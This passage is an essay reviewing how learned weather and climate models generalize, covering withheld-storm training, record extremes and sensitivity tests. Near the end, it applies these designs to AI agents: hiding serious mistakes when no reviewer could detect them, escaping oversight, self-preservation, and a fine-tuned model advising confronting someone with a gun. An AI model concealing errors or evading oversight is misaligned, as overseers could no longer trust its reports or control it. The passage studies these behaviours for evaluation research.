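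*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned climate models and found that their predictions diverged when the oceans were 2 K or 4 K warmer. The comparison did not allow carbon dioxide as an input. Carbon dioxide rose steadily throughout the training period, so a model could infer the date from it and learn when particular events, such as major El Niños, took place.

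The original ACE2-ERA5 does take carbon dioxide as an input. In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) ran it 37 times with observed ocean temperatures and the observed rise in carbon dioxide, then 37 times with the same ocean temperatures but constant carbon dioxide. The land warming disappeared in the second set. In physics-based models, most of the land warming remains when only the oceans change. Their land warms by 0.60 K between 1981 and 2014, compared with 0.90 K when all the observed influences are included and 0.96 K in ERA5.

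Carbon dioxide does warm the land, but over this period it did so largely by warming the oceans. ACE2-ERA5 had instead linked the warming directly to its carbon dioxide input. Nobody could have seen this in the historical record, because carbon dioxide and temperature rose together. In *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) therefore ask that the inputs of a learned climate model be explicit enough for experimenters to vary them one at a time.

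### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a case with a much simpler mechanism. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions almost perfectly in solar systems that were not in its training data, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. Kepler could predict orbits by fitting ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, so the network's accuracy didn't show which kind of rule it had learned.

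Their test, an inductive-bias probe, examines how a model generalizes from a little new data. The tester invents a new quantity that depends only on the true state of the system, trains the model briefly on a few examples, and looks at its predictions for other inputs. After many such rounds with different quantities, two scores summarize the result. In the simplest case, with a finite number of states and yes-or-no outputs, they are

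respecting state = Pr(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − Pr(same prediction | different states)

A model that gives every input the same answer gets 1 on the first score and 0 on the second, so both are needed. For orbits, where the state varies continuously, Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with a reference model that received the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer often made different predictions for orbits in similar states and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

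They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search returned a different formula for each of the five samples. With the reference model, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

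Experiments with models trained on the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. When Vafa and colleagues trained the models further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models had learned just enough about the board to predict the next move.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the design of the orbit model caused part of its failure. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn during training that neighbouring bins were related. They instead gave transformers continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the models could use. With 100 positions, the models' internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the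 force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough in Newton's mechanics because they give the planet's location and velocity.

The network with the longer history also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the lowest error would therefore have favoured Kepler's rule over Newton's. Pangu-Weather takes only the present state as input, so it cannot fit a curve through a long history. This may be one reason it did well with local disturbances. However, the probe tests whether a model's knowledge carries over to a new task after more training, while the weather experiments test how the model's own predictions respond to a disturbance.

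### Three conditions for an informative experiment

The wind-adjustment experiment is the most informative of the four on Pangu-Weather because the correct result is known in advance from theory, a model using a shortcut would predict a different result, and the disturbance is local.

Unless the right answer is fixed in advance, experimenters can find a physical explanation for almost any reasonable-looking result. For wind adjustment, theory gives the direction of the turn and roughly how long it takes. The warming experiments are weaker tests because, as Henn and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a definitive answer for an ocean 4 K warmer, and physics-based models provide only an estimate. Beucler and colleagues note that matching a reference model doesn't show that a machine-learned model matches the Earth. The evidence is stronger for results such as the extra warming of land, where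 physics-based models agree and theory explains why.

The hurricane experiment does not distinguish the mechanism from the shortcut, because both predict the same result. Hurricanes do not form in very dry air, so a network that had only learned to associate dryness with decaying storms would also have predicted that the seed in dry air decays. Hakim and Masanam describe what the model learned as a conditional association. The orbit models have the same problem, because Kepler's and Newton's rules agree on every undisturbed orbit. A sudden push to the planet would make the predictions differ. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions would be right again as soon as both came from after the push, while one that fits a single ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one for many steps. Artificial environments for testing an AI agent's goals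 likewise have to make the intended goal and a proxy lead to different behavior.

A local disturbance gives the model many more chances to fail. The North Pacific trough covered about 2.5% of the Earth's surface, so each region in the other 97.5% should have shown no response until the signal could have reached it. Warming every ocean at once leaves no unaffected region to check. Baxter and colleagues worked around this by changing only one input, which isolated its effect without confining the change to one place. That approach requires the tester to suspect the right input beforehand, whereas a local disturbance can expose a false long-distance link that nobody had thought of.

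## Withheld storms and record-breaking weather

The idealized experiments gave a trained model a starting state unlike any in its training data. Researchers can also remove one kind of weather from the training data, train a model on the rest, and test it on the kind they removed. This way, they know exactly what was missing from the training data.

### Training without strong hurricanes

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons. Meteorologists rank these storms from Category 1 to 5, and lower central pressure means a stronger storm. The team trained FourCastNet, an early learned model from NVIDIA, on five versions of the ERA5 record for 1979 to 2015.

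| Version | Training data |
|---|---|
| Full | Everything |
| noTC | No state with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which removes roughly all Category 3–5 storms and 25% of the data |
| Rand | As much data as noTC, but with all the strong storms kept and other states removed at random |
| noWP | No such low pressure in the tropical western Pacific |
| noNA | No such low pressure in the tropical North Atlantic |

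They trained each version five times from different random parameters, for a total of 25 models. The test set was the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which corresponds roughly to Category 5. Each forecast ran from 51 slightly different starting states.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day. Almost all the forecasts from Full and Rand showed its pressure falling below 970 hPa, but about a day too late. Every noTC forecast showed the storm weakening at first, and none showed its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days. A forecaster who relied on noTC would have expected a Category 3 hurricane and would have had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

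The results were similar for the other storms. When a forecast started a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, noTC deepened the storm for about a day and then almost stopped. When the forecast started a day after that point, noTC weakened the storm, back towards the pressures in its training data. Rand did about as well as Full, so the smaller amount of training data didn't cause noTC's errors.

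The usual scores did not reveal this, because Full, Rand and noTC had similar errors for global weather, tropical weather and Category 1–2 storms. Tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the points in global climate simulations, a figure cited in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026). If the squared error at those points tripled from the global average, that average would rise by just 1%, and Category 5 storms cover only a small part of that 0.5%. noTC also predicted the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well as Full did, because the large-scale winds that steer a storm are not rare.

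Checking for gradient wind balance would not have revealed the failure either. Full and noTC violated it to a similar degree within about 200 km of the storm's centre, although only Full could forecast the storms.

How the storms were removed may have contributed to the result. FourCastNet's training compares each starting state with the next two, so Sun and colleagues also had to remove the states 6 and 12 hours before each low-pressure state. If half of all storms at 990 hPa deepen to 985 hPa in the next six hours and the other half weaken to 995 hPa, the average outcome is 990 hPa. After the removal, only the weakening storms are left, and the best prediction becomes 995 hPa. noTC may therefore have learned, correctly for its own data, that storms near 988 hPa stop deepening. Removing whole storms would not avoid this, because only weak storms that stayed weak would be left.

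The experiment shows that FourCastNet's skill with Category 5 storms depended on strong storms in its training data. It is less certain how much the model could have learned from weak storms alone, without a misleading cutoff.

### Help from another ocean

noTC had in fact seen many pressures below 988 hPa, because winter storms outside the tropics often reach them. Those storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas a tropical cyclone runs on heat from condensing water vapour and has its strongest winds close to the centre. In the tropics, very low pressure nearly always comes with strong wind. In the middle latitudes it often doesn't. What noTC lacked was the combination of low pressure with everything else that makes up a strong tropical cyclone.

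Training on storms from another tropical ocean did help. noWP and noNA, each tested on the ocean whose strong storms were withheld from its training, predicted that every test storm would intensify, many to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, noWP did about as well as Full. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because the input implicitly encodes where on Earth each point is, so the network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean. The remaining gap may come from having fewer examples, since the western Pacific accounts for about half of the strong-storm data and the North Atlantic for about 9%.

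The rain that flooded Dubai in 2024 was a natural test of the same ability. It was roughly twice the region's highest value in the training data, yet GraphCast and the AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to a review by Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. The researchers who studied these forecasts attribute the success to similar rainstorms elsewhere in the training data. They call the effect translocation, meaning that a model applies in one place what it learned in another. The Dubai forecasts alone can't prove this explanation, because a model that could extrapolate from weaker rain would also have succeeded. The experiment with the two oceans is better evidence because its researchers controlled the training data.

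Like the rearranged pictures of stars and moons, a weather event can be out of distribution in one respect and familiar in another.

| Test | New to the model | Familiar to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 storm, noTC | A strong tropical cyclone | Equally low pressure outside the tropics | Failure |
| Category 5 storm, noWP or noNA | A strong tropical cyclone in that ocean | Strong tropical cyclones in other oceans | Partial success |
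| Dubai, 2024 | So much rain in that region | Similar rainstorms elsewhere | Success |

Meteorologists usually call an event unprecedented if it has no match in local history. But many learned models scale each variable by its global average and spread, so Sun and colleagues advise checking the whole globe before deciding that an event is new to a model.

Another withheld-storm experiment had a better result. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained StormGen, a model that generates hourly rainfall maps for southeast Texas. They withheld from training the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then used the model to generate 32 continuations from the start of each withheld storm. For a typical storm, 34.4% of the continuations came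 within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak, and this share did not fall systematically for more severe storms.

Unlike FourCastNet, StormGen was instructed by the researchers to produce an extreme storm. It was used to generate scenarios for flood planning, so it did not have to predict whether an extreme storm was coming. A model may be able to generate an event when instructed to, even if it would never forecast that event otherwise.

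### The dispute over records

Few groups can afford to retrain a model many times, so most studies of extrapolation test finished models on record-breaking weather from after the training period. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published the largest such test, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, in April 2026. For each point on land and each calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and counted any later value beyond these as a record. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting every grid point and time separately.

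Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with five deterministic learned models, which each give a single forecast rather than a range of possibilities. The five were FuXi, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the operational versions of the last two. Across all weather, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but HRES was better on records at nearly all lead times. The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, whereas physical equations have no such limit. They expect probabilistic learned models to share the problem because they train on the same data.

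Two studies from October 2026 dispute this. Both start from the cause of blurring in deterministic models: training on squared error rewards a forecast of the average outcome. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, show that even a perfect forecast of the average will look too mild on records. If μ is that forecast, Z the outcome and u the record, then

E[μ − Z | Z > u] = μ − E[Z | Z > u] < 0

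Suppose that on Monday, the best available information implies that Thursday's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. A forecast of 38 °C is right on average over many such Mondays. But on the 16% of Thursdays that break the local record of 40 °C, the average temperature is 41.1 °C, so the forecast is on average 3.1 °C too low. On Thursdays that exceed 42 °C, it is on average 4.7 °C too low. The error grows with the size of the record, even though the forecaster uses the available information perfectly and has no cap on its predictions.

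This argument explains the pattern in the learned models' errors, but it doesn't explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single run, not an average. In the example, a perfect single run might give 36 °C on one Monday and 41 °C on another. Its forecasts would still average 38 °C on the days that turned out to break the record, because nothing known on Monday distinguishes those days from the rest. Its typical error on those days would be 3.8 °C, compared with 3.2 °C for a model that forecasts the average. So if HRES has the smaller error on records, it must contain information that the learned models lack, run warmer than they do, or benefit from the way the forecasts were scored.

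Measured skill at forecasting temperature depends heavily on the reference data used for scoring. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice, scoring most learned forecasts against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored every model against both references, using a fixed set of records from 2020 and a coarser grid.

| Typical error on records, two days ahead | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
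|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat, against the operational analysis (°C) | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind, against the operational analysis (m/s) | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For heat, the ranking depends on which reference counts as the truth. For wind, HRES wins either way.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They also compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using the operational analysis for all three, and HRES still did better. This strongly supports their case, because GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned its operational version on that same analysis, including data from the test years. HRES probably does capture something about local peaks that these models miss, perhaps because it runs on a finer grid. That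 would be a real advantage, though not necessarily one in extrapolation.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

A fairer test measures how much probability a model gives to a record. Both October studies compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, over land in 2022. The second is Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*.

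| | Van Velthoven and colleagues | Wessel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learned ensembles | WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, GenCast-mini | WeatherNext 2, WeatherGen (operational GenCast) |
| Records broken | Heat, cold and wind, since 1979 | Heat, relative to 1979–2017 |
| Main reference | ERA5 | ECMWF's operational analysis |
| Improvement over IFS-ENS on heat records | 18–34%, two days ahead | 21–24%, three days ahead |

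The first study measures the improvement with a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the record. The second uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). Both scores include days without a record, so a model can't do well by always predicting records.

The learned ensembles also did better on cold records, by 34 to 41% two days ahead. For wind, three of the four models beat IFS-ENS by 16 to 19%, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

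Wessel and colleagues also counted complete misses, meaning records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. IFS-ENS missed 39 to 45% of records, depending on lead time, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen. When checked against 5,778 weather stations, all the ensembles missed a larger share of records, but the learned ones still missed fewer (50 to 52%) than IFS-ENS (62 to 63%).

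A simple statistical correction, which adjusts the ensemble's average and spread using its errors in earlier years, cut IFS-ENS's misses to 9–16%. The correction adds no knowledge of the atmosphere. A physics-based model can therefore contain the equations that produce heatwaves and still miss two records in five because its ensemble is too cool or too narrow. If a learned model had missed as many, people might well have concluded that it lacked the mechanism.

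The October results also have weaknesses. Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the learned models' lead on heat grew to 55–62% for records broken by at least two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes. But there were only 28 such cases, many probably from the same heatwaves, and IFS-ENS had forecast them about eight times too often. Much of the learned models' lead came from avoiding these false alarms. On the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than IFS-ENS's. When Wessel and colleagues switched the reference to ERA5, the ranking varied with the score and the time of day.

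Neither study shows that the models can extrapolate to weather that is new everywhere. A heat record for March may be an ordinary July temperature in the same place, and a record in one region may be common in another. WeatherNext 2 had also trained on data up to 2021, so its training data may already have included weather that broke some of the 1979–2017 records used in the second study. Wessel and colleagues accept that extrapolation limits may exist, but argue that any such limits do not currently make the models' forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble.

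Learned models do less well on the intensity of tropical cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues tested three learned ensembles on 178 cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for the storm's position than IFS-ENS in about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, and GenCast's operational version did so in 78%. Both underestimated the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, even though their developers had fine-tuned them on the operational analysis, which contains stronger storms than ERA5.

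Their winds and pressures nevertheless varied together almost as closely as in the analysis. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN, −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 in the analysis. FGN's loss scored each variable at each point separately, so it didn't directly reward this link. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the link doesn't show what mechanism the models learned. The training data also contained strong cyclones, so these results don't contradict noTC's failure.

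Researchers still disagree about how well learned models handle record-breaking weather. Messori and colleagues, whose November 2026 review covers only peer-reviewed comparisons, still judge physics-based models better on records, but note that almost all the evidence concerns deterministic models. Beucler and colleagues also treat unprecedented extremes as a fundamental limitation. For heat, I think the October studies make it hard to argue that learned models generally fail. The case against learned models is stronger for wind and cyclone intensity, although blurring and the weak storms in ERA5 could explain part of their poor performance.

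A failed test on records can thus have at least three causes besides a missing mechanism: the model was trained in a way that rewarded forecasts of the average, only days that turned out extreme were scored, or the reference gave the competing model an advantage. A withheld-data experiment is worth the effort because it can control for these causes. noTC and Rand had the same design, loss, amount of data and scoring, and differed only in the weather they were trained on, so none of the three can explain the difference between them.

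### Withholding situations from an AI agent

Developers could test an agent's goals in the same way. Suppose they train an agent to report its own mistakes in programming and in accounting, and want to know whether it will report serious mistakes after practising only on minor ones. They could train four versions:

- one on all the examples
- one without any serious mistakes
- one without serious mistakes in accounting
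- one with the same number of examples removed at random

They would then give every version serious accounting mistakes. If only the second version stays silent, good behaviour carried over from programming to accounting, but not from minor mistakes to serious ones.

Success would show that the behaviour generalizes, but not which goal produces it. An agent that wants to be honest would report the mistakes, and so would one that reports whatever a reviewer is likely to find. To tell these apart, the developers would have to withhold situations where the two goals would lead to different actions, such as serious mistakes that no reviewer could detect. If the agent stayed silent, it might have failed to notice the mistake, so the developers should also check that it can identify such mistakes when asked, much as StormGen could produce an extreme storm on request.

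The cutoff problem from the storm experiment applies here too. If developers remove every conversation in which a model refused a dangerous request, the only borderline requests left will be ones it agreed to. The model may then learn to agree to borderline requests, which would partly explain its failure on dangerous ones. Developers can avoid this by selecting conversations for removal based on their content, regardless of how the model responded.

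The computing power required is a larger obstacle. Sun and colleagues had to train each of the 25 models from random parameters, because a model already trained on all the data would have had the storms in its training set. One FourCastNet model took about seven days on four graphics processors, so the 25 models needed roughly 700 processor-days, and the team had chosen FourCastNet partly because it takes little computing power to train. In a later account, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that such experiments are rare because developers usually use their computing power to make better forecasts.

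Training a large language model from scratch costs far more than training a weather model, so developers would normally withhold situations only from fine-tuning, the much cheaper training that follows. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), for example, each fine-tuning run took 43 training steps on 5,400 examples of computer code. Before fine-tuning, however, the model has been trained on a vast amount of text, which probably includes stories and discussions about whatever the developers withhold. Finding and removing all such material would be difficult because no single number identifies a situation involving dishonesty the way 988 hPa identifies a strong storm.

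That experiment resembles the withheld-data design in that it fine-tuned models on code alone and then tested them on situations unrelated to code. One version of each model learned from code with security flaws and the other from secure code. In one test, the DeepSeek-V3.1 model trained on secure code suggested ending a friendship, while the version trained on insecure code suggested confronting the person with a gun. The secure version is the control, like Rand, and is needed because even training on secure code made behaviour somewhat worse. The result concerns bad behaviour spreading from a narrow task, so it doesn't show how far good behaviour spreads.

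Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, studied transfer between topics, though for survey answers rather than goals. Jo trained language models to reproduce the range of answers people give, and the models also matched people on new questions from the same domain. Transfer to other topics depended on how closely the topics were related, as politics is to trust in institutions. The training sometimes did unexpected damage, such as a loss of creative ability. These results fit the storm experiments, where strong cyclones in another ocean helped and winter storms did not. However, they don't show how to predict which situations a model will treat as related.

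Little is known about how different kinds of good behaviour relate to one another. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a benchmark of 37 behaviours, leaves open whether progress in one category carries over to others. It also tested for a common factor behind the scores, and self-preservation was the only behaviour negatively correlated with that factor. Good results on the other 36 would therefore be a poor reason to expect good results on self-preservation.

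When a developer reports that an agent behaved well in situations absent from its training, translocation also suggests asking how those situations differed from the ones in training. An agent that deals honestly with a new customer, or in a new language, may be like noWP, which was trained on strong storms in other oceans. This kind of generalization is useful, since most of an agent's work will be new only in such ways. An agent's first real chance to gain something by escaping oversight is a harder case. If every training situation had a grader, the agent had nothing comparable to learn from, and its good record elsewhere could be as uninformative as noTC's scores on ordinary weather.

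## Sensitivity and error growth: what a forecast depends on

Withholding storms shows what a model needed in its training data, but it requires retraining the model. Experimenters can instead take a finished model, change the starting state slightly, and measure how much the forecast changes. This shows which features of the starting state the forecast depends on. It can expose a shortcut even when the forecast is right, because the forecast may respond to the wrong features.

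### Gradients and adjoints

The measurement starts with one number from the forecast, J, such as the average wind energy over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours ahead. The sensitivity of J to the starting state X is the gradient

S = ∂J / ∂X

which has one value for every variable at every grid point. If the value for temperature at some point is 0.3 per degree, warming that point by 0.1 °C at the start raises J by about 0.03. The estimate holds only for small changes to that particular state.

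An example shows how models with identical forecasts can differ in sensitivity. Suppose an outcome equals an input, a. A second input, b, has no effect but always equalled a in the training data. The rules a, (a + b)/2 and 3a − 2b then all fit the training data perfectly. Their gradients with respect to a and b are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (3, −2), and only the first is correct. If b rises by 1 while a stays the same, (a + b)/2 is wrong by 0.5 and 3a − 2b by 2. Researchers can test an AI system in a similar way, by changing what it believes about its grader and measuring how its behaviour changes.

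With a state as large as GraphCast's, changing one input at a time would take more than 235 million forecasts. An adjoint, a companion to a physics-based model, finds J's sensitivity to every input in one backward calculation. It approximates the model's equations with straight-line relationships around one forecast, then works back from J, calculating at each step how strongly J depends on the state at that moment. Adjoints are hard to write, and the straight-line approximation usually fails after the first few days of the forecast.

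A learned model needs no separate adjoint because it is trained with backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the network to find how the loss depends on each parameter. The same procedure can compute how J depends on each input within minutes. These sensitivities are correct for the network, but the atmosphere's may differ, so researchers use the adjoint of a physics-based model as a reference.

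### Accurate forecasts with the wrong dependencies

In most comparisons with an adjoint, the learned model and the physics-based one differ in their variables, grids and starting data, and any of these could explain a disagreement. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, avoided this by using a simpler system, a layer of fluid heated from below and cooled from above, in which warm plumes rise and cold ones sink. One simulation supplied both the training data and the adjoint. They trained four networks on the same 50 runs, with the same loss, and tested them on 20 others. J was the average temperature in a small target region 20 steps ahead.

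They call agreement with the reference sensitivity fidelity, and measured it in two ways:

cosine similarity = (g · g_adj) / (‖g‖ ‖g_adj‖)

relative error = ‖g − g_adj‖ / ‖g_adj‖

Here g is the network's sensitivity map and g_adj is the adjoint's. Cosine similarity compares only the patterns, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Relative error also includes the strength of the response. In the toy example, the gradient (3, −2) has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the correct one but a relative error of 2.8, because its response is far too strong.

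| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Cosine similarity | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

All four models forecast well, with average errors below about 12% of the size of the true state for 100 steps. But three of them produced sensitivity maps less accurate than a map of zeros, which would have a relative error of 1. The adjoint's map showed a long band upstream of the target, along the side of a plume that later drifted into the target. Swin's map had scattered positive and negative patches near the target and little sensitivity along much of the band.

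A gradient describes only the response to tiny changes, so these errors might not have mattered in practice. To check, Chen and colleagues applied the same larger perturbations to the simulation and to the networks. Each network responded much as its gradient predicted, so its response differed from the simulation's. An ensemble run with such a network would give a wrong estimate of how uncertainty in the starting state affects the forecast.

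Four networks are too few to establish a general relationship between accuracy and sensitivity, and the most accurate one also had the best sensitivities. But Swin shows that accurate forecasts don't guarantee the right dependencies. The training loss compares states, so it constrains the gradient only indirectly. When inputs vary together in the data, as a and b do in the toy example, a network can have a low loss and still get the gradient wrong.

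Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network on Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations, and compared the network's sensitivities to its inputs with exact ones from the equations. The two could disagree most where the network forecast best. Small errors hardly grow in those regions, so a network can depend on the wrong inputs and still forecast accurately. Where errors grow quickly, a wrong dependence soon spoils the forecast, so training corrects it.

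### Checks without a matched adjoint

Most real forecasting systems have no matched adjoint. Chen and colleagues tried three substitutes on CTEFNet, a network that forecasts El Niño from the previous 12 months of ocean and atmosphere data.

They looked for sensitivities that were robust across events by averaging over 11 El Niños and then leaving out the strongest in turn. The main patterns remained, so no single event had produced them. A shortcut that the network uses in every event would also pass this check. Unstable sensitivities aren't always a fault because, as Higgs and colleagues point out, a small change in the state near a tipping point should change the sensitivities a lot.

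They also altered ocean temperatures and winds by realistic amounts and reran the network. Its El Niño forecast changed by about as much as the gradient predicted. This tested whether the gradient described the network's response, but not whether the ocean would respond the same way. All four convection networks passed a similar check, including the two whose sensitivities barely resembled the adjoint's.

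Only the comparison with known physics gives evidence about whether the network learned the mechanism. From about nine months ahead, CTEFNet's forecast depended on warm water in the eastern Pacific and westerly winds over the tropical Pacific. This fits the accepted account of how El Niño grows, in which warming weakens the trade winds, which lets more warm water move east. But those conditions also precede El Niño in the historical record, so a network that had learned only the correlation might depend on them too. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with known dynamics, not as direct validation.

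### Cyclone Xynthia and other storms

Cyclone Xynthia killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. An earlier study had used the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model, to calculate how the storm's winds over the Bay of Biscay depended on the state of the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) made the same calculation with SFNO, a learned model.

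The maps looked very similar. In both, the storm's strength depended mainly on a filament of moist air about 40 km wide, inside a band of moisture some 700 km across. As the lead time grew from 24 to 48 hours, SFNO's sensitivities moved west, where the air had come from. Adding a perturbation built from the sensitivities strengthened the storm's winds, and subtracting it weakened them by a similar amount. CW3E's *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025), a summary from the research centre that led the work, reports that this response closely resembled the physics-based model's.

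The evidence comes from a single storm, Xynthia, and a comparison made by eye. SFNO's training data included Xynthia, but Baño-Medina and colleagues argue that the storm would have had little effect on the network because it appeared in only 0.01% of the training samples. They found one clear fault. The forecast was sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, and they know of no physical reason for this. Such a sensitivity could be a shortcut, and it appeared in the same forecast as the realistic sensitivities.

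Other models have done worse. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) examined the sensitivities of GraphCast and NeuralGCM. In the team's 2026 results, as summarized by Higgs and colleagues, GraphCast lacked the upstream pattern that physics predicts and overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold, while NeuralGCM's sensitivities were noisy from one height to the next. The reference was again a different kind of model, so some of these discrepancies may not be errors in the machine-learned models.

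*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) uses such gradients, computed backward through GraphCast, to adjust a forecast's starting state. Higgs and colleagues report that Vonich and Hakim cut GraphCast's ten-day errors by 86% this way. The adjusted state may be closer to the real atmosphere, or it may partly cancel GraphCast's own errors. Either would improve GraphCast's forecast, so the improvement alone can't establish which occurred.

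Running the adjusted state in a physics-based model is a stronger test. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (Pu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) used FuXi's gradients to find, for 12 tropical cyclones outside FuXi's training data, the perturbation of a given size that grew most over five days. It then inserted these perturbations into WRF, a physics-based model. For Typhoon Chanthu, the perturbation shifted the forecast track by more than 1,400 km in both models. In WRF, it grew more than random perturbations of the same size and more than errors taken from earlier forecasts.

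Pu and colleagues did not search for WRF's own fastest-growing perturbation, so one that grows faster may exist. They also did not perturb humidity, and they filtered out features smaller than about 200 km. For large-scale errors in wind and temperature, though, their result is good evidence that FuXi learned a real dependence.

### The butterfly effect

In any chaotic system, small errors grow. If their energy doubles every day whatever their size, making the starting errors a thousand times smaller reduces their energy a millionfold and keeps the forecast useful for about 20 more days. Another such reduction would add another 20 days, so accurate enough measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

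The atmosphere doesn't seem to work like this. Meteorologists use "butterfly effect" to mean that smaller errors grow faster. Tiny errors grow fast in thunderstorms, then spread outwards and eventually disturb the largest weather systems. Better measurements therefore bring diminishing returns. If halving the starting errors adds a day to the forecast, halving them again adds half a day, and so on, the total gain can never exceed two days.

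Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for this behaviour in six learned or hybrid models, using perturbations a thousandth the size of today's uncertainty in the starting state. For comparison, they ran ICON, a physics-based model. On its finest grid, 2.5 km, error energy grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. They also checked where the errors grew, at what scale, through which winds, and whether growth slowed for larger perturbations.

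| Model | Early growth of tiny errors | Where they grow | Implied limit of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | Very fast | Where it rains | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather and Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a CPU | Slow | As in ordinary ensemble forecasts | None |
| GraphCast on a GPU | Fast | Almost everywhere | About 15 days |
| NeuralGCM on a GPU | Moderately fast | Almost everywhere | About 17 days |

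GraphCast's fast error growth came from numerical noise, though a tester who measured only the growth rate might have mistaken it for the butterfly effect. GPUs, the graphics processors that usually run these networks, often round numbers more coarsely than ordinary processors (CPUs) do, and the rounding errors can be larger than the perturbations in the experiment. On a CPU, the fast growth vanished in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and GraphCast's errors shrank about fivefold. GenCast also showed noisy growth, but Selz and Craig could not run it on a CPU.

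One safeguard is to run the same forecast twice without a perturbation and check that the results are identical. This catches randomness between runs but can miss rounding errors, because identical states round in the same way. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran this check, but because of that gap they also used higher numerical precision. When they lowered the precision, errors grew noticeably faster.

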